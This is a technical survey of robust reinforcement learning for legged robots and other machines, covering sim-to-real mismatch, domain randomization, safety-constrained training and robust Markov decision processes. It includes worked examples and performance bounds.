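# Robust Reinforcement Learning for Robots under Parameter Changes, System-Identification Error and the Sim-to-Real Gap

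## Three ways training and deployment come to differ

Reinforcement learning produces a robot's control software by trial and error. A program tries commands, scores the results, and shifts towards the commands that scored well. Most trials take place in a physics simulator, and the finished software then runs on a machine whose physics differ from the simulator's. Robust reinforcement learning is the set of methods for making the software work despite this difference. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness as the ability to cope with variations or uncertainty in the environment. For robots, these are mostly variations or uncertainty in physical quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength.

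### What the robot learns, and where

The state describes the robot and its surroundings at one instant, including joint angles, joint speeds, the tilt of the body and the ground underfoot. An action is a command, which for a walking robot is usually a target angle for each joint. The dynamics, or transition model, is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. If the rule is random, it gives a probability for each possible next state. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into actions.

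A robot usually senses much less than the full state. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot. The policy receives 45 numbers, including the body's turning rate, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, and the velocity an operator has requested, and it outputs 12 joint angles. The inputs don't include ground friction, although it affects whether the robot falls.

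Designers express the task as a reward, a number attached to each step. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, got two-legged robots to walk with fewer than ten reward terms: points for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting the feet properly and for not having fallen, and deductions for a tilted torso, crossing feet, extreme joint positions and jerky commands. The return adds up the rewards over time, with later ones counting less:

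$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so roughly the next 100 steps count when γ is 0.99, and roughly the next 33 when it is 0.97. Seo and colleagues found 0.97 better for simple walking and 0.99 better for copying long human movements. The walking policy deployed on a real robot in *SHOES* (Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka, 2026) issues 50 commands a second, so 100 steps last only two seconds. The value of a state is the expected return from there onward under a given policy, and training searches for a policy with high value.

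That search usually takes tens of millions of interactions (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*). On hardware this would mean months of continuous operation, with mechanical wear, damaging falls and a person always on hand to reset the machine. In simulation, Naik and colleagues ran 8,192 robots in parallel for 250 million steps in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. A single real robot taking 50 steps a second would need 58 days for the same number of steps. Robots can learn from scratch on hardware, and Tsuruhara and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a real four-legged robot learned to walk in 20 minutes. But they caution that this approach can use data inefficiently and needs careful supervision early on. The standard practice is therefore to train in a simulator and hope that the policy works on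 the real robot.

### One robot, three mismatches

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) lists three situations in which training and deployment may differ. Physical parameters may change after deployment, engineers may have estimated the model from limited experience, or the simulator may differ from the hardware.

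An imaginary four-legged robot weighing 15 kg can have all of these problems at once. Its policy was trained on a single nominal model, the engineers' best guess at the dynamics. They estimated the friction between its feet and the floor from a 30-second recording. The real motors deliver torque slightly after each command, whereas the simulated motors respond at once. A week into service, the robot picks up a 3 kg load.

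The load is a parameter perturbation, a change in physical parameters between training and use or during use. Weighing the robot more precisely before training would not have helped, because the 15 kg figure was correct at the time. Measuring in advance can establish the range of loads the robot will carry, but not which load it is carrying at a given moment.

Two experiments illustrate the damage. Tsuruhara and colleagues fitted shoes to a four-legged robot trained barefoot, which changed its mass, its friction and the shape of its feet. Commanded to walk backward at 0.30 metres per second, it reached about 0.10. In simulation, with more unusual footwear, including skates and Japanese geta, the unadapted policy fell in 55% of trials. Shoes change geometry as well as numerical parameters, so the floor test by Naik and colleagues is a cleaner test of parameter changes. On a wet vinyl sheet,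 a policy trained at one fixed friction value fell in 3 of 10 trials, while one trained across a range of friction values never fell. On carpet the two performed almost the same. The wet-vinyl result is in the expected direction, but the sample is tiny. If the policies were equally good, all three falls in the twenty trials would involve the same policy about one time in five.

The friction estimate has identification error, the difference between estimated and true parameters. Part of this error is variance. If *n* independent measurements each have random noise of size σ, their average is off by about σ/√n, so taking four times as many measurements halves the error. This is the only kind of mismatch that engineers can reduce just by collecting more data, and only if the data carry information about the parameter.

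Recorded motion often does not determine a robot's physical parameters. The sideways force from the floor on a foot can be at most the friction coefficient times the vertical load, so data from a foot that never slips give only a lower bound on the coefficient. Even an hour of careful walking would not rule out higher values, but a few deliberate skids would be enough to identify the coefficient. *TAM* (2026), a paper on robot arms, describes the general problem that the recorded motion may excite only part of the dynamics, in which case several parameter settings explain the same data equally well.

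The slow motors are a structural mismatch, an error that no setting of the simulator's parameters can remove. Bao and colleagues explain that a motor's electrical dynamics smooth out and delay the torque command. Suppose the real torque follows the command through a simple lag with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and motor strength is the simulator's only adjustable motor parameter. Fitting that parameter to a recording of a leg swinging once a second gives a best estimate of 98% of nominal strength. Fitting it to a leg shaking eight times a second gives 50%, with a leftover error half as large as the command itself. Both estimates are wrong, because the motor's strength never changed from nominal. A longer recording of either motion would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

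*TAM* lists saturation, delay and hidden internal states among the motor effects that a few parameters describe badly. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) likewise separates errors that parameters can capture from those they can't when correcting simulators of walking robots. Its simplest correction changes the parameter values. For the other errors, it adds a small neural network to the simulated motors.

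The boundary between identification error and structural mismatch depends on the model. If engineers add a time constant to the simulated motor, the lag becomes another parameter to estimate, and more data helps again. But they can't do this for every effect. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no parameter setting makes the simulator match the real system. In the paper's test on a real robot arm, a policy trained in simulation to push a puck failed in all 6 trials. Using the simulator only to learn how to explore, then learning the task on the real arm, succeeded in 6 of 6.

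### Reality gap and performance gap

The third situation on Zhang and colleagues' list usually goes by the name of reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, define its dynamics part as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The reality gap is the dissimilarity, under some measure *D*, between the simulator's distribution over next states and the real one, averaged over the states *s* and actions *a* that occur on the real robot. The definition also includes a corresponding term that compares simulated with real sensor readings. Both wrong parameter values and missing physics contribute to the gap, so structural mismatch is only the part that tuning cannot remove.

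The performance gap concerns one particular policy π. With *J* for expected return,

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

Successful transfer requires both a small gap and a high real return. Aljalbout and colleagues write the goal as making the gap small, but a policy that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality would meet that goal if it were taken literally, because its gap is near zero.

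They also argue that the performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, and there are reasons to believe them. Some errors don't affect the reward. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene poorly but still assigns every policy exactly the right value. Feedback corrects for other errors. For example, a robot that sags a little under an unexpected load can measure the sag at its joints and push harder at the next command.

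More detailed simulation can also make transfer worse. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained three different legged robots to navigate by sight and found that policies from lower-fidelity simulation transferred better. The detailed physics ran slowly, so the policies got less practice, and they overfitted to its inaccuracies. A simple model of the robot's motion, built from real data, did better. The result may well not hold for tasks where contact forces decide success, such as grasping.

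Training on a model that is accurate on average can also produce a bad policy. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about a single crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly.

### Why optimisation makes model errors worse

Errors in a simulator can raise or lower the score of a gait that engineers wrote by hand before testing it there. Training favours gaits whose scores the errors raise, because it keeps whatever scores well, and a gait can score well by being good or by benefiting from an error.

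Suppose ten candidate gaits would each earn a reward of 50 on the real robot, and the simulator overestimates or underestimates each by 5 with equal probability. Although the errors average zero, the gait that looks best is almost certainly overestimated (all ten are underestimated only once in 1,024 cases), so the engineers expect 55 and get 50. If the gaits differ in real reward, the engineers can also choose a worse one. For example, a gait that would really earn 44 but scores 49 in simulation beats one that would earn 50 but scores 45.

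Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias and write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\geq\; 0$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, ξ for the physical parameters, and Ĵₙ for the average return over *n* simulators with randomly drawn parameters. The highest value of Ĵₙ across policies is, on average, at least as high as the best policy's true expected return. This holds even when the parameter errors are unbiased, and the expected overestimate does not grow as *n* rises.

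The problem is worse in real simulators than in the coin-toss example, because reinforcement learning compares far more than ten candidates and because a structural error is the same every time, so training can move steadily towards policies that exploit it. If a simulator omits the motors' lag, for example, a late and violent correction of the foot works because the torque arrives instantly, and nothing in the reward discourages the policy from relying on this. Bao and colleagues report that policies trained without motor filtering are often overly aggressive or badly timed, and that these policies become unstable on hardware.

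Dann and colleagues conclude that a learned simulator should be chosen to minimise the largest difference between a policy's real and simulated value, over all policies of interest, rather than to maximise average prediction accuracy. They prefer this criterion because training could produce any of those policies.

### From one-step error to return

How much can a small error in the dynamics cost? Take one policy and the same rewards in both worlds. Write *V* for its value under the real dynamics *P*, and V̂ for its value under the simulated dynamics P̂. The reward at the current step cancels, and adding and subtracting one term gives

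$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}V(s')\Big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\Big]$$

where *s′* is the next state. Let *d* be the largest total variation distance between *P* and P̂ over all states and actions. Total variation distance is the greatest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If values lie between 0 and V_max, the first term is at most γ·d·V_max. If Δ is the largest value error in any state, the second term is at most γΔ. So Δ ≤ γ·d·V_max + γΔ, and therefore

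$$\Delta \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma\, d\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If the simulator misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step (d = 0.01), the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 / 0.01 = 99. This guarantee therefore does not rule out an error in the predicted return almost as large as the highest possible value.

Part of the blame lies with the derivation, which charges for a fresh error at every step even after the real and simulated robots have already gone separate ways. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. That overlap shrinks by a factor of at worst 1 − d per step, which yields

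$$\Delta \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}$$

For the same numbers, this bound is about 49.7. It cannot be tightened, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of models that reaches it. In one model, a robot stays in a state with reward 1 forever. In the other, it has probability *d* at each step of moving to a state with reward 0, where it stays. This can naturally be read as a 1% chance of falling per step. At 50 steps a second, such a robot lasts two seconds on average, while a simulator that omits the falls shows it walking indefinitely.

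Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 points out of 100 would require a *d* of about 0.001. These figures are for one fixed policy. The bound doubles when engineers train the best policy for the simulator and compare it on the real robot with the best policy for that robot. For a task of *H* steps, Wagenmaker and colleagues give an equivalent bound, a loss of at most 2H²d. With 100 steps and d = 0.01, that is 200, twice the most that the robot could earn.

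Even d = 0.01 is optimistic for physics simulators. If the simulator and the real robot are both deterministic and their outcomes differ by a micrometre, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. For continuous states, Dann and colleagues suggest measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which account for how far apart two outcomes are.

Transfer can still succeed, as the policies of Naik and colleagues and of Seo and colleagues ran on real robots without further training. But their success cannot rest on one-step accuracy alone. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a less demanding version of the bound, in which model error counts only at the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. An error in modelling skidding then does not affect the bound if the simulated robot never skids. However, training determines which states the policy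 visits, and it favours those where the simulator overestimates the robot's performance.

### Which methods suit which mismatch

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the remedies into those that reduce the gap by improving the simulator and those that leave the gap in place and make the policy tolerate it or adapt to it. For example, domain randomization trains one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, and worst-case training prepares the policy for the most harmful dynamics in a chosen set. The pairing below is approximate because most working systems combine several methods. The drawbacks listed are based on Bao and colleagues.

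| Source of mismatch | In the walking robot | What more data before training achieves | Methods that suit it | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter perturbation | The 3 kg load | Gives the range, not the current value | Domain randomization; worst-case and adversarial training; adaptation while running | Overcautious behaviour; a policy that keeps adapting is hard to verify |
| Identification error | Friction from a 30-second recording | Shrinks the variance, if the motion is informative | Better system identification; training across the values that the data leave open | Laborious; misses later drift |
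| Structural mismatch | The lagging motors | Nothing, while the form of the model stays the same | Learned corrections to the simulator; further learning on the robot | Needs costly real data; corrections may fail outside the recorded conditions |

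## Training across randomized simulators

Domain randomization is one of the most widely used of these methods, and it is easy to add to an existing training program. Engineers choose a probability distribution ν over the physical parameters ξ, usually a range around the best estimate of each. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return averaged over that distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

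Here J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ. If ν puts all its probability on one value of ξ, this is ordinary training on the nominal model.

### The training loop

An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends with a fall or a time limit. The program repeats three steps:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every randomized parameter and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
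2. Run the current policy in thousands of simulated copies in parallel, each with its own draw.
3. Pool the results and adjust the policy so that commands which led to better returns than expected become more likely.

In the basic version, the policy acts on the robot's ordinary sensor readings, as it will on hardware, without receiving the drawn values.

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gives a typical setup for a four-legged robot. The program ran 4,096 copies on one graphics card and varied foot friction, the bounciness of the feet, body mass, starting joint positions and starting velocities by 5 to 20% of their initial values. It also made the terrain higher and rougher as training progressed. Other projects randomize delays and sensor noise. The noise can be an offset drawn once per episode, which imitates a badly calibrated sensor, or a new value drawn at every step, which imitates jitter.

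Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, list exact values for a much simpler machine, a motor-driven cart with a pendulum hinged to it. The policy has to move the cart so that the hanging pendulum swings upright. The version that worked on hardware randomized three motor constants by 5%:

| Randomized quantity | Best estimate | Range in training |
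|---|---|---|
| Inertia of the motor's rotor | 3.90 × 10⁻⁷ kg·m² | 3.71 to 4.10 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Torque per ampere of current | 7.67 × 10⁻³ N·m/A | 7.29 to 8.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Voltage the spinning motor generates, per unit of speed | 7.67 × 10⁻³ V·s/rad | 7.29 to 8.05 × 10⁻³ |

Xu and Tran calculated how strongly each parameter affects the motion and chose these three because their influence is low to moderate. The ranges grew from zero to their full width over the first 100 episodes. In an ideal motor the last two constants are equal, so drawing them separately produces some simulated motors that could not exist. This hardly matters at 5% but could at 50%.

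### From synthetic images to legged robots

The method began with images. He and Xu (2026) recount in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector in 2017 using only synthetic pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2018, Peng and colleagues extended the idea to dynamics by randomizing mass, friction, damping and delay. Their policy pushed objects on a real robot without further training, which is known as zero-shot transfer.

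In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) improved their simulator before randomizing it. They worked with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. They took a Minitaur apart to measure and weigh its pieces, and first simulated its motors with the textbook model, in which torque is proportional to current. A controller that worked well in this simulator often failed on the real robot, which sank to the ground or could not lift its feet. A real motor's torque levels off at high current, so they added that curve to the simulator, along with a delay they measured by sending the motor a brief voltage spike and timing the reported movement. They then randomized the physics of the improved simulator, and the robot trotted and galloped.

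He and Xu conclude that randomization alone was insufficient, and that it should cover only the uncertainty that remains once the motor model is accurate. The physics supports this view, because randomizing motor strength makes the simulated motor too weak or too strong at every current, but never accurate at low current and weak at high current. Eight years later, *Isaac Sim-to-Real* also reported that transfer was difficult until the simulator included a neural network that imitates the real motors.

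### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing parameter ranges by hand takes repeated trials on the robot and becomes harder as the number of parameters grows. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single simulator and widens the ranges as the policy improves.

Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, and the program draws its value uniformly between them. For the control policy, both limits start at the value calibrated on the real hand. Most episodes are ordinary training. In the remaining ones the program runs a test:

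1. It picks one parameter at random and sets it to its lower or upper limit, again at random. It draws all other parameters from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy and records how many times the policy reached its goal.
3. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit inward. Otherwise the limit stays where it is.

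Suppose the calibrated friction is 1.0 and the step is 0.05. When the policy succeeds often enough at 1.0, the upper limit of the training range moves to 1.05. If the policy then performs poorly at 1.05, the limit stays there until the policy improves. The lower limit moves separately, so the final range may run from 0.6 to 1.2 if low friction is easier to handle than high friction. Akkaya and colleagues measure overall progress by the average logarithm of the ranges' widths, so doubling every range adds about 0.69.

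This procedure is a curriculum, in which easy conditions come before hard ones. Xu and Tran's results suggest that the order can matter a great deal. Their policy never got the pendulum upright in simulation when four parameters were randomized by 10% from the first episode. When the ranges widened gradually over 500 episodes, it succeeded in all 100 trials without added noise.

The Rubik's Cube policy trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Existing software chose which faces to turn, and the policy only had to carry out the turns. Packt Hub, quoting OpenAI's blog, gives a success rate of 60%, and 20% for the hardest scrambles. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the system also coped with disturbances absent from training, such as prods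 from a stuffed giraffe.

Careful modelling also helped here, even with automatic widening of the randomization ranges. The original simulator moved the two outer joints of each finger together, but on the real hand one bends before the other. Akkaya and colleagues added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this, calibrated the model against recorded motion, and found that performance improved significantly.

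The procedure tests one limit at a time while the other parameters take typical values, so a policy can pass every test and still fail when friction, mass and delay are all extreme at once. It also widens the ranges according to success in simulation, which does not show whether they include the real robot's parameters.

Training now takes far less computation than it did then, but the way researchers choose randomization ranges has changed less. According to He and Xu, the choice is still largely empirical, although a 2024 system called DrEureka used a language model to propose both the rewards and the ranges, and matched human-designed training.

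### Why it can work without real data

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a robot must do well on hardware even though its training used no measurements from that hardware.

A policy's loss in a simulator is the best return any policy could earn there minus the return this policy earns. Suppose there are *M* equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real robot exactly, and that some policy loses at most *C* in every simulator. That policy's average loss is then at most *C*. The domain randomization policy has the highest average return and therefore the lowest average loss, so its average loss is also at most *C*. Its losses over all *M* simulators then add up to at most *MC*. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in any one simulator, and therefore on the real robot, is at most *MC*.

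What remains is to show that a policy with a small *C* exists. If any two simulators differ clearly in the outcome of at least one action, such a policy can begin by trying the actions that tell them apart. It discards the simulators that don't fit and then acts optimally for the one that is left. If some simulators are nearly identical, it may never find out which one is right, but confusing them also costs less. For that more general case Chen and colleagues prove that the domain randomization policy's loss over *H* steps is at most of the order

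$$D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}$$

where *D* is explained below. The loss grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the robot keeps running.

The result depends on four assumptions, and walking robots strain most of them:

- The real robot is among the simulators. This excludes structural mismatch.
- The robot can get from any state to any other in at most *D* steps on average, if it acts well. That is reasonable for an arm moving through free space. A legged robot that falls and cannot get up violates it, and Chen and colleagues show that the loss can then grow in proportion to *H*, which is as bad as possible.
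- Training finds the best policy exactly.
- The policy has memory, because it needs past observations to work out which simulator it is in. Tan and colleagues' policy used only current sensor readings, so the theorem does not apply to it. Policies that use their history can adapt while they run, as the Rubik's Cube policy did.

The bound also scales poorly with *M*. Five parameters with ten possible values each give 100,000 simulators. Even with *M* = 100, *D* = 10 and the unknown constant factor set to 1, the bound falls below the worst possible loss only after about 2.6 billion steps, or 20 months of continuous operation at 50 steps a second. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, attribute part of the problem to uniform ranges, which ignore any data already available from the robot, and study distributions fitted to such data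 instead.

Adding simulators may increase the loss much less than the upper bound allows. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a loss below the order of √(DMH), which grows with the square root of *M* instead of its 1.5th power. The theory is best read as an explanation of how transfer without real data is possible, and is of no use for predicting how a particular robot will perform.

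### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Real parameters vary continuously, so no random draw matches the robot exactly. For this case, Chen and colleagues divide the main term of the bound by the probability that a draw lands close to the real robot. That probability is zero if the real robot is far outside the ranges, and the guarantee then disappears. Very wide ranges make the probability small and the guarantee weak. Doubling the width of five ranges cuts the probability by a factor of 32.

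The 15 kg robot from earlier illustrates the first problem. Varying its mass by 10% in training covers 13.5 to 16.5 kg, and a 3 kg load brings it to 18 kg, outside that range. The policy may still work at that mass, but its training doesn't ensure this. The engineers can widen the mass range, but they can't do the same for the lagging motors because the simulator has no lag parameter.

Randomizing simulator parameters over too wide a range makes the policy worse under ordinary conditions. Suppose a robot stays upright at speeds up to 2μ metres per second, where μ is the floor's friction coefficient. Its reward is its speed if it stays upright and zero if it falls, and the policy has to choose one speed without measuring the friction. The real floor has μ = 0.8, so the robot could safely walk at 1.6 m/s.

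If training draws μ between 0.7 and 0.9, the best speed is 1.4 m/s, which is safe on every floor in the range. If training draws μ between 0.2 and 1.0, the best speed drops to 1.0 m/s. The robot then walks more slowly on the real floor and would still fall on 37.5% of the floors in its training range. To never fall, it would have to walk at 0.4 m/s, which would lower its average reward from 0.625 to 0.4. If the policy could detect the friction as the robot walked, its average reward could be 1.2.

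Xu and Tran's hardware tests are consistent with such an effect. They tried several training settings and used a filter to smooth the motor commands in all of them, because an earlier policy without a filter had broken the cart's plastic wheel in about two seconds.

| Randomized in training | Pendulum upright in simulation, strongest disturbances | On hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 or 83 of 100 trials, in two runs | Failed |
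| Three motor constants, by 5% | 100 of 100 | Worked |
| The same three and hinge damping, by 10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| All physical parameters, by 10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |

The simulated results come from policies trained with gradually widening ranges, except for those trained without randomization. The settings differ in the number of parameters, the width of the ranges and how quickly they widened, among other things, so the failures can't be attributed to width alone. Xu and Tran describe the evidence as coming from a limited campaign. Still, 10% is not a wide range for legged robots, and *Isaac Sim-to-Real* used up to 20%. Probably no width is right in general. A robot that has to walk on both carpet and wet vinyl has much more to gain from variety than the cart, which stayed in one laboratory and already had an accurate model.

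### Good average return and broken safety limits

In the friction example, maximising average reward led to a policy that falls on more than a third of the floors. An obvious remedy is to make safety a separate requirement. Engineers define a cost, such as a charge for each collision, and require the expected total cost to stay within a budget *d*. With domain randomization this becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big]\le d$$

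where C(π, ξ) is the expected total cost, discounted in the same way as the return. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, point out that a policy can meet this requirement in simulation and still break the limit on the real robot.

One reason is that the requirement applies to an average. Suppose engineers allow the robot to fall on at most 10% of the simulated floors. It can then walk at 0.56 m/s, which is safe wherever μ is at least 0.28. If the real floor has μ = 0.25, the robot falls every time.

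The other reason is that all the simulators may be wrong in the same direction. In a two-action example from As and colleagues, the policy is rewarded for reaching a state but must not reach it with probability above 51%. The bold action reaches it with probability 51% in every simulator, and the cautious action with probability 50%. On the real system, both probabilities are one percentage point higher. Domain randomization chooses the bold action, which meets the limit in every simulator but exceeds it on the real system, no matter how many simulators are drawn.

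As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term for the distance between simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy encounters. The distance term has the same factor of γ/(1−γ) as the earlier bound on return. If training adds a large enough penalty to the cost wherever the simulator is inaccurate, a policy that stays within the budget in simulation also does so on the robot.

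Nobody can calculate that penalty without real data. SPiDR, whose name stands for sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization, substitutes the disagreement among simulators. At each step, the program gives the current state and action to *n* further simulators with randomly drawn parameters. Each predicts the next state, and the program adds up the variances of the predictions over all components of the state:

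$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here *c* is the original cost, s′ᵢ,ⱼ is component *j* of simulator *i*'s prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When a robot stands with its feet planted, friction hardly affects the next state, so the predictions agree and the penalty is small. In a fast turn, slightly lower friction causes a skid, so the predictions spread out and the policy learns to avoid such turns or take them more slowly. The rest of the training loop stays the same. In simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the policies within budget, and using up to 32 added little training time.

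As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both machines, while ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on hardware. On the Go1, this budget result also held with a different learning algorithm. SPiDR's added caution did little to reduce reward. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and hardware. On the car, SPiDR earned more because the ordinary policy drove too fast and overshot its target.

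A third method in the Go1 tests, the risk-averse algorithm RAMU, followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. RAMU ran with its default settings, so this result probably understates what it can do.

SPiDR's safety guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true model error. As and colleagues show that a suitable λ makes the penalty large enough with high probability if the real dynamics are close to the randomized mixture and the simulators' predictions always keep some minimum spread. Engineers can't confirm the first condition without data from the robot, because simulators that all omit the same motor lag can agree closely on a wrong prediction.

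The method can still help with omitted physics. In one simulated test, the race car trained in a simulator that lacked some of the test simulator's physical effects, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within budget. This may be because fast, sliding manoeuvres are sensitive to both the randomized parameters and the missing physics, so penalizing sensitivity to the parameters also discourages manoeuvres that the missing physics would affect. The penalty can also keep a robot away from manoeuvres that are safe in reality but hard to predict in simulation.

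## Planning for the worst dynamics in a set

Domain randomization maximises the average return, so the policy can still fail in some of the simulators it trains on. Worst-case planning maximises the return under the least favourable dynamics that the engineers consider possible. In the friction example, it would produce the slow walk that is safe on every floor.

### The robust Markov decision process

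A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single dynamics with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains all the dynamics against which the policy must perform well. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The standard form comes from two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The planner solves

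$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;J(\pi,P)$$

where J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P. This is a game in which the engineers choose a policy, and an imagined adversary who knows that policy then picks the dynamics that hurt it most.

If the real dynamics belong to the set, the solution is guaranteed to earn at least the worst-case return that the planner calculated. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the same reasoning works for sets estimated from data. If such a set contains the true dynamics with 95% probability, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. The guarantee may still be worthless if the set includes a frictionless floor, because the best guaranteed return may then be that of a robot that stands still.

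### Three ways to measure distance

Engineers usually build the set around the nominal model. For each state and action, they include every distribution over next states that lies within some radius of the nominal one. Write *p* for the nominal probabilities and *q* for an alternative. Three common distances are

$$\text{total variation: } \tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-p(s')|,\qquad \text{chi-square: } \sum_{s'}\frac{(q(s')-p(s'))^2}{p(s')},\qquad \text{Kullback–Leibler: } \sum_{s'}q(s')\ln\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}$$

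Suppose a robot's next step has a 0.9 probability of leaving it upright, a state worth 10, and a 0.1 probability of making it stumble, a state worth 0. The expected value under the nominal model is 9. The adversary shifts probability towards the stumble until the distribution reaches the edge of the set.

| Distance | Radius | Highest probability of a stumble | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
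| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| Chi-square | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 7.9 |

The radii are on different scales. A KL radius of 0.10, for example, would allow a stumble probability of about 0.26.

The distances also differ in how they treat outcomes that the nominal model rules out. The chi-square and KL formulas only make sense if *p* is positive wherever *q* is, a condition that *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its definitions. If the simulator never produces a fall from some state, neither kind of set includes a model in which the robot can fall from that state, however large the radius. A total variation set has the opposite problem. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 10% of the probability to any state at all, such as one where the robot lies upside down across the room. The Wasserstein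 distance avoids both problems because it increases with how far the adversary moves the outcome.

### The robust Bellman equation

Planners rarely compare whole policies directly. They calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, using an equation named after Richard Bellman. The robust version adds a minimum:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')\Big]$$

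Here 𝒫ₛ,ₐ is the set of allowed next-state distributions for state *s* and action *a*. Robust value iteration starts with any guess for *V*, puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeats.

This iteration converges because the right-hand side is a contraction: it brings any two guesses for *V* closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most *d* in every state. Their averages under any fixed *q* then also differ by at most *d*. If every number in a list changes by at most *d*, so do the smallest and the largest, so the minimum over *q* and the maximum over actions preserve this bound. Multiplying by γ reduces it to γ*d*. Exactly one *V* therefore satisfies the equation, and each sweep multiplies the error, the largest difference from that *V* in any state, by at most γ. When γ is 0.99, reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial value takes at most 459 sweeps.

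### Replacing the search over distributions

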